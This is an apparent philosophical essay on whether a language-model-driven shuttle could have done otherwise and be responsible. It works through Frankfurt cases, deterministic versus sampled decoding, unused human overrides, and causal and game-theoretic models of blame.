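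A copy's output is an unusual prior sign because it doesn't cause what the original does. But both outputs follow from the same program and the same input, so the case falls under the first side of the dilemma, which also covers a sign that only accompanies a deterministic cause. An incompatibilist, who thinks that determinism rules out responsibility, will therefore say that the shuttle could never have been responsible, with or without an intervener. Someone who accepts Fischer's account can say that the idle intervener leaves guidance control intact, if a program can have it. A deterministic program thus makes it easy to build an exact Frankfurt case, but the case won't persuade an incompatibilist.

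Sampling with a known seed belongs here too. The copy needs the same seed and must have made the same number of draws. If the intervener doesn't know the seed, she can say only that the probability of braking is 0.73, even though the next draw is still fixed. She may have to act as if the draw were truly random, but on the incompatibilist's view her ignorance doesn't make the act any freer.

The variation at temperature zero is also deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives the same answers. The answers look random to each user because she can't see the other requests. An intervener who copied the whole batch could predict the original, and if the shuttle's computer serves nobody else, there are no other requests to copy.

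Suppose she can copy only the shuttle's own request. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty in effect tested such a copy by comparing texts run alone with the same texts run in batches. The copy was right more than 99.8 per cent of the time and failed only when the two leading scores were nearly equal. An intervener can measure the gap between those scores, and some existing systems already use it to decide which steps to recalculate exactly. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that between 8 and 18.6 per cent of steps are recalculated in the models they consider.

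The copy can therefore be wrong only when there is a near-tie, though a near-tie does not guarantee an error. Pereboom's buffer case has the same structure, except that there the condition is necessary for a different decision, not for an error by a copy. The intervener could do nothing whenever the gap was wide and take over whenever it was narrow.

### Filtering a random draw

If the draw is truly random, the intervener cannot use a copy of the program to predict the act. The copy will compute the same probabilities, but its draw is independent of the original's. Before the original draw, she can know only that the shuttle will brake with a probability of 0.73. On this side of the dilemma, *go* remains possible until the program has picked *brake*.

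She could interfere in advance whenever *go* was possible, but softmax never gives it a probability of zero, so she would interfere every time. She could also remove *go* from the options. Top-k sampling is similar. It keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. With k set to 1, the shuttle is certain to brake. A draw of 0.41 would have picked *brake* without the restriction, so the restriction didn't change what happened on that occasion.

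This is a version of Hunt's blockage that anyone can inspect, and it seems to strengthen the complaint against Hunt. A sampling decoder with one permitted token does exactly what a greedy decoder does, and greedy decoding is deterministic. Even if the random draw still takes place, it can no longer affect which token the program picks, so it is hard to see how it could matter to responsibility.

The remaining possibility is to wait for the draw and filter the result. The program picks a token, and a monitor reads it before it reaches the brakes, replacing *go* with *brake*. Suppose the program picks *brake* and the monitor does nothing. The shuttle was going to stop either way, so this is a Frankfurt case about the *outcome*. But the monitor, like the lock on Locke's door, constrains only the outcome. The program could have produced *go*, so this is not a Frankfurt case about its *output*.

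To test whether the filtered output is a robust alternative, we need a case of wrongdoing, because Pereboom's definition concerns wrongful acts. Suppose instead that someone has set the monitor to replace *brake* with *go*. The program picks *go* without the monitor intervening, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian. The program could have picked *brake*, but the monitor would then have changed that to *go*.

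That alternative is a complete command with the right content, which makes it much more substantial than a blush or a raised eyebrow. If the monitor had replaced it, we would blame whoever set up the monitor and not the program. Widerker ties responsibility to decisions, so on his view it may look like the alternative that PAP requires. But Pereboom also requires that the agent could have taken the alternative voluntarily, knowing what it would mean for her blame. Here, a number from a noise source determined whether the program produced *go* or *brake*. The program could have produced *brake*, but whether it did was not up to the program, unless sampling can amount to choosing, which is a separate dispute.

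So the filtered output is probably not robust in Pereboom's sense. The case still isn't a counterexample to PAP, because the same consideration counts against holding the program responsible for *go*. Those who value flickers only as evidence that nothing determined the act will be satisfied with the filtered output, but a machine's circuit diagram could have given them the same evidence.

A buffer serves the intervener better than a filter on the final command. Suppose the shuttle's software rejects *go* unless the model has first written a line stating that the crossing is clear. The model may still pick *brake* after writing the line. A monitor watches for the line and would force the shuttle to brake as soon as it appeared. On this occasion the model never writes it, and brakes by itself.

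Nothing determined in advance whether the line would appear, but the model could not have commanded *go*. Pereboom had to stipulate that Joe could not choose honestly without first paying attention, whereas here a software rule guarantees the corresponding step. The monitor still acts on text the model has already generated, but it does so before the model can give the command. The timing objection can also be met if the software sends commands only at fixed intervals and the monitor works quickly enough, because a forced command can then leave at the same instant as an unforced one.

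To test PAP with this case, we would again have to make the act wrongful. The model would have to write a certain line before it could brake, and a monitor would respond to that line by forcing it to go. If the model never writes the line and drives into the pedestrian, it is in Joe's position, because it could have written the line but had no reason to think that doing so alone would remove the blame. For anyone who thinks that a randomly sampled program can be responsible at all, this would be a Frankfurt case that doesn't assume determinism and leaves only a flicker of freedom. If no rule enforced the line, however, the model might brake without writing it, and the monitor would again have to filter the command itself.

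## Arguments over whether a program could have done otherwise

Suppose the shuttle's program picks *go* and the shuttle hits a pedestrian. A program that samples its commands might have picked *brake* in exactly that state, while one that uses greedy decoding would have picked *go* every time. Most writers on AI and free will deny that this difference means only the sampled program could have done otherwise. Some think that either program may have had alternatives, and others think that neither made a choice. Followers of Frankfurt doubt that alternatives matter.

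### Alternatives at the level of agency

The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps the requirement that Frankfurt rejected. He counts a system as having free will if it meets three conditions:

1. *Intentional agency.* It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities.* It has different courses of action to choose from.
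3. *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

Under the test for the last condition, the shuttle's belief that a pedestrian is ahead is a difference-making cause of its braking if the shuttle would not have braked without that belief and would brake in similar circumstances with it.

List judges whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour assumes that it does. He takes this method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts as an agent anything we can usefully and extensively predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. List is more cautious and treats a good explanation of this kind only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Free will in his sense is also not enough for moral responsibility, which requires a capacity for moral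 thought. Great apes plausibly have free will without being morally responsible.

List denies that a chess computer has free will, even though it seems to choose when it considers every legal move and picks the one its objective function ranks highest. He argues that we can describe it just as well as a rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning choice. He says the same about a thermostat. He admits in a footnote that if we need the objective function to state the rule, the description may still involve choice. By this standard, a shuttle that brakes whenever its radar detects something within ten metres presumably has no free will either. A shuttle run by a language model is harder to classify, because we can inspect all its computations, but a list of them would hardly explain why it braked.

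### Four states

A greedy program still seems to fail the second condition, since its present state determines what it does next. List replies that a system can be deterministic under one description and indeterministic under another. He made the formal argument before his work on AI, in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2012). There he represents the world as a system that moves from state to state over time, and calls each possible path a history. The system is deterministic if any two possible histories that agree up to some moment also agree from then on.

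He then adds a second, coarser set of states, the ones a theory of human behaviour would include. Each fine state belongs to exactly one coarse state, but a coarse state can contain several fine ones. Four fine states are enough to show the consequence.

| Fine state now | Fine state next | Coarse state now | Coarse state next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | undecided | braking |
| 2 | 4 | undecided | driving on |
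| 3 | 3 | braking | braking |
| 4 | 4 | driving on | driving on |

Every fine state has a single successor, so the system is deterministic under the fine description. It isn't deterministic under the coarse description, because "undecided" is followed by "braking" in one history and by "driving on" in another. If the shuttle is in state 2, driving on is the only physically possible action. But braking is *agentially* possible, which for List means that it happens in some coarse history that matches the actual one so far.

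States 1 and 2 could be two runs of a greedy program in which *brake* and *go* are almost tied and rounding determines which one the program picks. An account of the shuttle's beliefs and goals would not include the rounding.

The obvious objection is that the outcome is open only because the coarse description omits detail. A shuttle in state 2 was never going to brake, and saying that it could have seems to mean only that a shuttle in state 1 would have. Several critics similarly argue that physical facts cannot be set aside. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model on assumptions to which he thinks List is committed. In this model, physical determinism makes it impossible to do otherwise at the agential level too. *Compatibilist libertarianism* develops an example called the atomic slit case to show that physical information bears on what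 an agent can do.

List replies in *Agential possibilities* (2023) that each level of explanation, such as chemistry or economics, has its own notion of possibility, and that questions about what an agent can do belong to the theory of agents. This theory has to assume that agents have alternatives, because it explains why someone did one thing rather than another. List sees no reason to call the fine description correct and the coarse one mistaken.

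This defence is stronger for people than for programs. Nobody can explain or predict a voter's choice from the state of every particle in her body, whereas an engineer can copy a program's full state and run the copy first to predict what the program will do. List could fairly reply that running the copy predicts the command but doesn't explain it. He also denies that predictability threatens free will. Friends who know his tastes can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant, but he still chooses it.

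### Luther and the wide gap

Martin Luther, when told to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church, allegedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett took this as a free act by someone who could not have acted otherwise. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

This is harder to say about a program with equally firm commitments. Suppose the score for *brake* exceeds the score for *go* by ten, a gap that no plausible rounding error could close. If the coarse description includes the strength of the program's reasons, every fine state that fits it leads a greedy program to brake. By List's formal definition, driving on was then not agentially possible. The program would therefore have alternatives when its reasons are nearly balanced, but not when they overwhelmingly favor one action.

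List could describe the program even more coarsely, mentioning what it believes and wants but not how strongly. That would restore the alternative, but only by making alternatives very easy to have. He does not discuss such a program, so this difficulty is an inference from his definition. The same difficulty may arise for Luther, but nobody can check whether some arrangement of his neurons, compatible with all his convictions, would have led him to recant.

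### Functional free will

Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, used the same three conditions in a 2025 study and reached the bolder conclusion that generative AI meets all of them, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. Neuroscience News reports that he examined two agents built on large language models: Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone that has the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. Because the drone is fictional, it can show only that a machine of that description would meet the conditions.

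Martela says these agents have *functional* free will, which he distinguishes from *physical* free will. List agrees with most of the approach but dislikes the label because it may suggest that functional free will is an inferior kind. He thinks free will is always a property of agents, and that there is no physical kind to compare it with.

ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains the second condition in Martela's account, which is having alternatives. This requires internal mechanisms, such as deliberation and foresight, that give the agent several real options, but it does not require escaping causality. A greedy program that writes out the consequences of braking and of driving on, and then picks a command, would seem to meet this condition. Random sampling would add nothing to its alternatives.

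Sampling might even count against the program. ZME Science describes the third condition as requiring that actions come from the agent's own states or intentions and are not random. With scores of 2 for *brake* and 1 for *go* and a temperature of 1, the program chooses *go* more than a quarter of the time, despite its lower score. It is doubtful that those commands meet the condition. The deterministic program is therefore the better candidate for free will on Martela's account, as far as these summaries allow us to apply it.

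### Sampling without authorship

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that neither program chooses anything. He starts from the claim that only an agent capable of commitment can be morally responsible. Such an agent can take an act as its own, answer for it, and later stand by it or repudiate it. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed himself to a course of action, but someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has not.

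Keshet argues that commitment requires *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning thoughts that are about something for the thinker herself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect. Since he takes free will to be authorship of one's acts, he concludes that language models have no free will and cannot be responsible.

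Sampling does not help, because randomness makes an output less determined without making it anyone's own. Keshet extends this argument to models that reason in several steps before answering. A model may generate several answers and return the most common one, but counting answers is different from judging which is best supported by reasons.

His point about randomness is convincing and does not depend on his theory of commitment. If a greedy program does not choose, raising the temperature will not make it choose. But this leaves open whether the greedy program chose in the first place, which depends on whether it has intrinsic intentionality. List and Keshet disagree about the evidence for that. Keshet regards talk of a model's beliefs as a convenient way to predict its behaviour, while List thinks that if we cannot explain a system without such talk, that is good evidence that it really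 has beliefs. List also holds that a system could have free will without any conscious experience, whereas Keshet requires a standpoint from which the system's own states mean something.

Keshet supports his view by describing training as a process in which a model learns to predict the next token of human text and never samples from its own outputs. This leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers also use. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well. Reinforcement learning does not give a model intrinsic intentionality, but it means we can't infer that a model lacks intrinsic intentionality on the grounds that it has only ever copied patterns in human text.

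### A thousand shuttles

Philosophers raised a similar objection to chance long before language models existed, against the view that people are free because physics leaves their decisions open. If a random event in your brain tips you towards coffee instead of tea, it is unclear what control you had over getting coffee. List reports that Mele calls this the *luck problem*. List writes that an agent needs forks "amongst which we can choose".

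Programs that sample their actions illustrate the problem. Suppose we start 1,000 copies of the shuttle's program in the same state, apart from their random draws, with a score of 2 for braking, a score of 1 for driving on and a temperature of 1. About 730 will brake and about 270 will drive on. All the copies receive the same camera images, have the same goals and compute the same scores, so those that drive on differ from the others only in the number they draw.

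A defender of indeterminism could reply that chance picks only between options the agent already had reasons for. If a lorry is following too closely for a hard stop, the program has some reason to brake and some reason not to, and whichever command it picks will reflect one of those reasons. This may explain why either command would be the program's own, but it doesn't explain why the program picked one and not the other, so the luck objection still stands on that point.

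All the copies assigned *go* a probability of 0.27 with a pedestrian in front of them. If we can hold anything against a program, it should probably be this, and we should hold it against the 730 copies that braked as well. Himmelreich says something similar about the commander who controls only a risk. If the gap between the scores were ten, only about one copy in 22,000 would drive on, and luck would have very little effect on the outcome.

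List raises this objection against others, but it also threatens his own account. A sampled program with a known seed has the same structure as his four-state system. The seed is part of the fine state, so the fine state determines the command. No description of the program's beliefs and goals includes the seed, so at that level both commands are open. If a fork that depends on the seed is just the outcome of a random process, a fork that depends on rounding seems no better, because in both cases something outside the program's reasons determines which branch it takes.

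List can appeal to his third condition here, because once the program has formed the intention to brake, that intention makes the difference to whether the shuttle brakes. But the alternatives then arise earlier, when the program forms one intention or the other, and nothing at the level of agency makes the difference to which one it forms. List has shown how a deterministic program could have alternatives, but it is less clear that he has shown how the program could control which one it takes.

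### Temperature and reasons

Frankfurt argues that responsibility does not require an alternative, as do Fischer and Ravizza. They did not write about language models, but their view implies that the temperature matters only if it changes how the program's mechanism responds to reasons.

Suppose the program gives *brake* a score of 2 and *go* a score of 1 when it detects a pedestrian, and the reverse when it detects a drifting plastic bag. The last column below shows how much the reason changes the probability of braking.

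| Decoding | Brakes for a pedestrian | Brakes for a bag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Temperature 8 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

The greedy program responds perfectly to the difference between a pedestrian and a bag, even though it has no alternative in the physical sense. At a temperature of 8, the program is almost equally likely to issue either command, whatever it detects. So in this example, raising the temperature makes the program's next command more open but weakens its guidance control.

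The last column also shows how often swapping the pedestrian for the bag would change the command if the random draw stayed the same. At a temperature of 1, the program brakes for a pedestrian if the draw is below 0.73 and for a bag if it is below 0.27. With a draw of 0.41, it brakes for the pedestrian but would have driven through the bag, while with a draw of 0.10 it brakes for both. The reason therefore changes the command only when the draw falls between 0.27 and 0.73, which happens 46 per cent of the time.

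Fischer's definition of moderate responsiveness has a gap when applied to programs that choose their actions by random sampling. The definition requires only one possible case in which the agent acts on a reason to do otherwise, and a sampled program will do otherwise in some possible case whatever its reasons are. To keep the requirement from becoming trivial, we would have to insist that the program does otherwise *because* of the reason, and presumably that the reason shifts the probabilities by more than a negligible amount, though Fischer gives no threshold.

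Keshet objects to this whole approach, arguing that a language model fails even the compatibilist's conditions because statistical correlations govern its behaviour and it does not recognise reasons as reasons. Keshet's argument, like Battaglia's similar one, is more convincing about ownership than about responding to reasons, since a mechanism made of learned correlations could still vary its behaviour with the reasons in the right way.

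Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, tried to test whether a deterministic program could have compatibilist free will. Porter set a language model's temperature to zero, gave it moral dilemmas, and then introduced personal relationships and social pressure. The model changed its judgments in response to new information and to inconsistencies in its earlier answers, and Porter takes this as evidence of compatibilist free will.

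The experiment shows that a program can revise its moral judgments without sampling. But Porter would have counted the hypothesis as refuted only if the model's decisions had stayed the same, so the hypothesis could easily pass. A model that changes its answer under social pressure may be responding to the pressure rather than to a reason. A stricter test would vary one morally relevant fact and then one irrelevant fact, and check that only the first changed the answer. Porter left tests at higher temperatures for later work.

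### Which facts to hold fixed

Defenders of PAP can also answer Frankfurt by saying that Jones could not have acted otherwise in one sense but could have in another, and that PAP is about the second sense. In *Alternative possibilities in context*, Kaiserman examines this contextualist reply, for which he once had some sympathy.

The reply draws on a standard theory of words like "can". "Tom can't speak French" may mean that the rules forbid it, that he never learned the language, or that he is wearing a gag. According to the theory, such a sentence means that something is incompatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts we hold fixed. Jones could not have voted differently if we hold Black's presence fixed, but he could have if we don't.

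Programs let us list the senses of "could have done otherwise" in some detail. The table shows whether the program that hit the pedestrian could have picked *brake* in each sense, assuming the sampled program draws its random numbers from a seed.

| Facts held fixed | Greedy program | Sampled program |
|---|---|---|
| Its complete state, including any seed | No | No |
| Its scores, but not the seed | No | Yes |
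| Its beliefs and goals, but not its exact scores | Yes, if the scores were close | Yes |
| Only that its software and brakes were in working order | Yes | Yes |

List also considers two weaker senses and rejects them. In the first, an agent could have done otherwise if she would have succeeded had she tried. This counts someone as able even if an obsession prevents her from ever trying. In the second, the agent needs only a general disposition to succeed when she tries. A pianist who freezes at an audition may still have the disposition to play the sonata perfectly, but she can't play it at that moment.

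Kaiserman argues that the contextualist cannot find a sense that does what PAP needs. It must excuse someone like Ann, whose kleptomania causes her to steal a bag, without excusing Jones. He first tries List's proposal, which holds the agent's psychological state fixed. Jones could have done otherwise on this proposal, but so could Ann, because her state of mind is compatible with somebody injecting her with an instant cure before she reaches the bag. If we rule out the cure by holding the surroundings fixed too, we have to explain why we don't also hold Black fixed. (List himself does not answer Frankfurt in this way. Kaiserman notes that he prefers a version of the flicker defence.)

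A second version of Ann's story makes the problem worse. Ann decides for her own reasons to steal the bag. If she had decided not to, her dormant kleptomania would have taken over and made her steal it. The backup is inside her, so nobody can dismiss it as part of her surroundings. She seems fully responsible, although the same disorder makes the theft unavoidable in both versions and only the cause of the theft differs.

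Kaiserman thinks the neglected strength of Frankfurt's paper is that it gives a general method for constructing cases, as well as an example. The method starts with any case in which someone's inability to do otherwise, in any sense of "could", seems to excuse her. It keeps the circumstance that made the act unavoidable, but changes the case so that her own reasons cause the act before that circumstance can. She still could not have done otherwise, but this no longer excuses her.

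The philosopher Joseph Campbell has proposed a sense of "could" that blocks the recipe. It lets us ignore any factor that played no causal part in the act, so Ann could have done otherwise in the second version but not in the first. Kaiserman accepts that this may make PAP true, but objects that it does so by borrowing the causal facts that Frankfurt said were important. In the same way, one could defend the claim that all bachelors can walk on Mars by using a special sense of "can" that takes account of whether someone is an unmarried man, but we would learn nothing about bachelors from its being true.

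Frankfurt cases can also involve software. Suppose a corrupted routine overwrites the command from a shuttle's driving program with *go*, and the shuttle hits a pedestrian. In a second version, the routine overwrites the command only if it is *brake*, and the program picks *go* by itself. The shuttle could not have received the command *brake* in either version. To find out whether the program or the routine was at fault, an engineer would check the log to see which one wrote the command, and would not need to settle what "could" means.

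Kaiserman's argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks PAP can be defended with a suitable sense of "could". It does not prove that alternatives are irrelevant, because an incompatibilist can still insist that nobody is responsible for a determined act, whatever caused it.

### What an override takes away

These positions also differ on what a machine loses when a human can override it. We can separate the program's choice of a command, its execution of the command, and the outcome for the shuttle and the pedestrian. None of the writers applies his view to an unused override in this way, so what follows is inference.

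An ordinary stop button affects only the outcome. A monitor that intercepts commands before they reach the brakes also keeps the program from acting otherwise. Someone who watches a faster copy of the program, and can then change the original's scores before it decides, can keep it from choosing otherwise.

On List's view, the loss of alternatives is serious only if it affects what the program can choose. With a stop button, the program can still either brake or try to drive on, though it cannot reach the other side. The person with the fast copy leaves only one decision open to the program, either to brake or to drive on, even if she never intervenes. To defend the program's free will, List would presumably have to appeal to a flicker of freedom, such as the program's ability to trigger her intervention.

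Keshet would say that a program has no choices for an override to remove, only outputs and their effects. He leaves responsibility with the designers, deployers, users and institutions around the machine. Someone persuaded by the luck objection might add that, for a sampled program, the operator mostly removes luck. If she watched all 1,000 copies and never failed, the 270 that picked *go* would also stop, and the pedestrian's safety would no longer depend on a random draw.

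On Fischer and Ravizza's view, an idle override can rule out any other choice, act or outcome without reducing guidance control, provided that it stays outside the program's mechanism. Whether a restriction inside the mechanism reduces guidance control depends on how the program would respond to different reasons. Suppose one engineer makes the program always take its highest-scoring command, and another deletes *go* from its vocabulary. With a pedestrian ahead, both programs are certain to brake, so the answer to List's question about alternatives is the same for both. But the first would drive through a plastic bag, while the second would brake whatever was ahead.

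## Formal models of an unused override

So far, judgements about who controlled the shuttle have come from imagined cases, and people disagree about what those cases show. Some philosophers and computer scientists model such cases as equations or games, then calculate who caused an outcome or who could have prevented it. Anyone can check the calculation, but two people who describe the same equipment differently may get opposite answers.

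### The braking shuttle in four variables

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and each of the others has an equation that determines its value from other variables. To find out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, we set it to that value and solve the other equations again.

Four variables are enough for the braking shuttle, each of them 1 for yes and 0 for no:

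- B: the program brakes.
- R: the operator is ready to press the button.
- P: she presses it.
- S: the shuttle stops.

The override fires if the program fails to brake and the operator is ready, so P = 1 if B = 0 and R = 1. The shuttle stops if the program brakes or the override fires, so S = 1 if B = 1 or P = 1. In the actual case, B and R are both 1, so P is 0 and S is 1.

Lawyers often use a but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The program's braking fails this test because, if we set B to 0, P becomes 1 and the shuttle stops anyway.

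The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that copes with backups like this. In the version that Halpern (2015) gives in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. both of them happened;
2. the outcome would not have happened if the event had been different while some chosen set of other variables (possibly none) kept the values they really had; and
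3. no smaller part of the event meets the second condition.

In the shuttle case, we hold the idle override fixed at its actual value, P = 0. If we then set B to 0, the shuttle doesn't stop, so the braking is an actual cause of the stop. The operator's readiness is not an actual cause, because the program still brakes when we set R to 0.

Holding P at 0 serves the same purpose as Fischer's rule about triggering events. But guidance control requires much more than causing a stop. A boulder that rolled onto the road and stopped the shuttle would pass the same test for causation.

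### One broken wire, three descriptions

To model the case where the program fails to brake and the operator does not press the button, we need a variable W for whether the wire between the button and the brakes is intact. The shuttle stops if B = 1, or if P and W are both 1. P no longer has an equation, because whether the operator presses the button is now up to her.

If the wire is intact, the program's failure to brake and the operator's failure to press are both but-for causes in the model, as expected, because either braking or pressing would have prevented the collision.

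If the wire is broken, the program's failure is still a but-for cause. Changing P alone makes no difference, whatever we hold fixed, and neither does changing W alone, because nobody pressed. Changing both would have stopped the shuttle, so on Halpern's definition the pair is a cause of the collision, and the operator's not pressing is *part of a cause*. His example is a forest fire started by lightning and an arsonist's match, either of which would have been enough. He adds that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes on his definition. In that ordinary sense, the operator's not pressing would be among the causes of a collision that she could not have prevented.

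We can avoid this by treating the broken wire as a background fact instead of a variable. The shuttle then stops if and only if the program brakes, and the operator's not pressing has no causal role.

We get the opposite result if we replace W with a variable for whether the break blocks a signal, which happens only if she presses. She didn't press, so this variable was 0. If we hold it at 0 and let her press, the shuttle stops, so her not pressing is now a cause by itself.

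| How we describe the broken wire | The operator's not pressing is |
|---|---|
| A background fact | not a cause of the collision |
| A variable alongside the button | part of a cause |
| An event that would block her signal | a cause |

All three descriptions are of the same wire, and the last also fits the case in which a saboteur would have cut it if the operator had reached for the button. The difficulty Clarke found in Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of the penned-in sharks therefore arises here too, as a problem of which variables to choose.

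Halpern discusses a similar problem, in which an engineer flips a railway switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. On some choices of variables, flipping the switch is a cause of the train's arrival. This is because we can suppose that she hadn't flipped it while holding fixed the fact that no train ran on the left-hand track, in which case the train is on neither track and doesn't arrive. Halpern would exclude this scenario because it is less normal than what actually happened.

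A signal that passes through a broken wire is abnormal too, so this remedy would remove the last row of the table. But a scenario in which a ready operator sees the program fail and doesn't press also seems abnormal, and we needed that scenario to show that the braking caused the stop. Someone has to decide which abnormal scenarios to allow. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) stresses that the choice of model needs a justification because causation is relative to a model.

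### Beckers on Jones and Black

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) is surprised that the huge literature on Frankfurt cases hardly uses causal models, since these models show that the causal structure is "entirely unproblematic". In his version, Jones poisons Smith. If Jones had not done so, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. The equations have the same structure as those for the braking shuttle, and the poisoning causes Smith's death on every definition of causation that Beckers favours or seriously considers.

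He then defines responsibility. An agent is responsible for an outcome if her action caused it and she believed that some other action would have

- made the outcome less likely, or
- left it equally likely but made it less likely that she would be the one to cause it.

The second possibility covers cases like a firing squad of ten, each of whom is certain that the others will shoot. No single shot changes the probability of death, so nobody would be responsible without this clause. It makes each shooter responsible because each could have refrained from being a cause. Beckers agrees with Frankfurt that someone can be responsible for an outcome that was going to happen anyway, even if she knew it was. But his account still requires the agent to *believe* that another action was open to her.

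Making the outcome less likely takes priority over making oneself less likely to be a cause of it. Beckers imagines an assassin who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that his partner will set off a bomb. The assassin turns on a switch that guarantees the explosion. Because of how the detonators are wired, this lowers the probability that he will be a cause from 0.6 to 0.4. He is still plainly responsible, since he made the explosion certain.

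Beckers uses this structure to criticise Braham and van Hees, whose formal account of responsibility he considers the most influential. They use game theory, in which each person picks a strategy and a single function turns the strategies into an outcome. Black's strategy is to make Jones kill Smith if Jones doesn't do it unprompted. Smith therefore dies if Jones poisons him or if Black adopts this strategy, and since both are true, both men count as causes. Braham and van Hees reply that the question was only about Jones. Beckers answers that a theory can't be defended by citing only its sensible results. The objection matters more for overrides, because we do want to know about both parties. On Braham and van Hees's account, the operator's policy of being ready to use the override would be a cause of a stop that the program made by itself.

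Beckers does not discuss the dead button, but his own definition surprisingly makes the operator responsible for the collision. Roughly, he counts an action as a cause if it is a necessary member of some set of facts that was enough to produce the outcome, provided that the opposite action would not have contributed in the same way. The program's not braking and the operator's not pressing are together enough for a collision, whatever the state of the wire. The program's not braking is not enough on its own, because with an intact wire the operator could still have stopped the shuttle. Her not pressing is therefore a cause, much as each of two assassins is a cause when their bullets reach the victim's heart at once. Because she also believed that pressing would help, she counts as responsible, whereas Fischer, McIntyre and Clarke excuse people in her position. Treating the wire as background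 would excuse her too, but nothing in the definition requires this.

Beckers also assumes that the agent has control. For a machine, he counts any action that results from the correct operation of its program as under its control. This assumption is convenient for an engineer, but Battaglia and Keshet deny it.

### Blame and the reliability of the backup

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure blame on a scale from 0 to 1. For each alternative the agent had, they take the probability of the bad outcome given what the agent did, subtract its probability given the alternative, and reduce the result if the alternative was burdensome. The degree of blame is the highest of these results.

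In the earlier example, the operator mistakes the pedestrian for a shadow and would overrule any braking. The program doesn't brake, and the shuttle hits him. If the probability that she would have overruled braking was 0.9, braking would have lowered the probability of a collision from 1 to 0.9, so the program's degree of blameworthiness is 0.1. If she was certain to overrule it, the degree is 0.

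Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept the same result for Jones. He causes the death by poisoning and intends it, but if Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness for the death is 0. They defend this with the example of an army that would declare Smith the winner of an election if he lost. If the army was certain to succeed, they think, someone who voted for Smith is not to blame for his victory. They add that in real life nobody could be certain that the army would succeed.

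This apparent defence of PAP depends on whose probabilities we use. Jones has never heard of Black. As Beckers points out, Jones believes that Smith's death depends entirely on the poison, so by his own probabilities his blameworthiness is 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the user of the definition put in whatever probabilities seem appropriate, because they do not always want the agent's own. A drunk driver may sincerely think he is safe, and a doctor may think a drug is harmless because he didn't read the warnings.

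The blameworthiness of the operator with the dead button depends almost entirely on whose beliefs we use. It is close to 1 on her own beliefs, because she thought pressing the button would save the man, but 0 on the beliefs of someone who had tested the button that morning. To choose between these figures, we have to decide what she ought to have known.

### Who could have guaranteed a different outcome?

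Several AI papers use a simpler definition, on which an agent is responsible for an outcome if she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. They call this *counterfactual responsibility*. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) presents it as Frankfurt's definition and quotes him as writing that a person is responsible "only if he could have done otherwise".

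Those words are in Frankfurt's paper, but they state the principle he set out to refute. PAP also gives only a necessary condition for responsibility, while these papers treat having an alternative as sufficient. Neither point affects their mathematics, but a reader who took the results as applications of Frankfurt's view would be attributing to him a principle he rejected.

We can work out what the definition implies for the shuttle if the program acts first and the operator sees what it has done.

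| Case | Is the program responsible? | Is the operator responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| The program brakes, and the shuttle stops | No | No |
| Nobody uses a working stop button, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody presses a dead button, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian | Yes | No |
| Nobody uses a takeover control that can also release the brakes, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian | No | Yes |

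In the first case, the program could not have guaranteed that the shuttle would keep going, because the operator might have stopped it. So nobody is responsible for the stop, although the program made it happen. Frankfurt, by contrast, would hold Jones responsible. Jiang and Naumov mention another notion, "seeing to it" that something happens, which requires only an action that guarantees the outcome. By that standard, the program is responsible for the stop.

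The last row follows from the phrase "whatever anyone else did". If the program had braked, the operator could have released the brakes, so braking guaranteed nothing. It doesn't matter that she was unlikely to do so. On this definition, a sufficiently powerful takeover control removes all responsibility from the program even if the operator is asleep. (Jiang and Naumov say in a footnote that responsibility for what machines do should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. A "yes" for the program can be read in that way.)

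The main theorem in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) concerns arrangements with two possible outcomes in which everyone knows all the earlier moves. In such an arrangement, somebody is always responsible if and only if it is an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that, however events unfold, at some point one agent can guarantee either outcome. The operator with the takeover control is a dictator, so that arrangement has no gap. The operator with a stop button is a dictator only if the program fails to brake, so that arrangement has a gap, and nobody is responsible for the stop in the first row.

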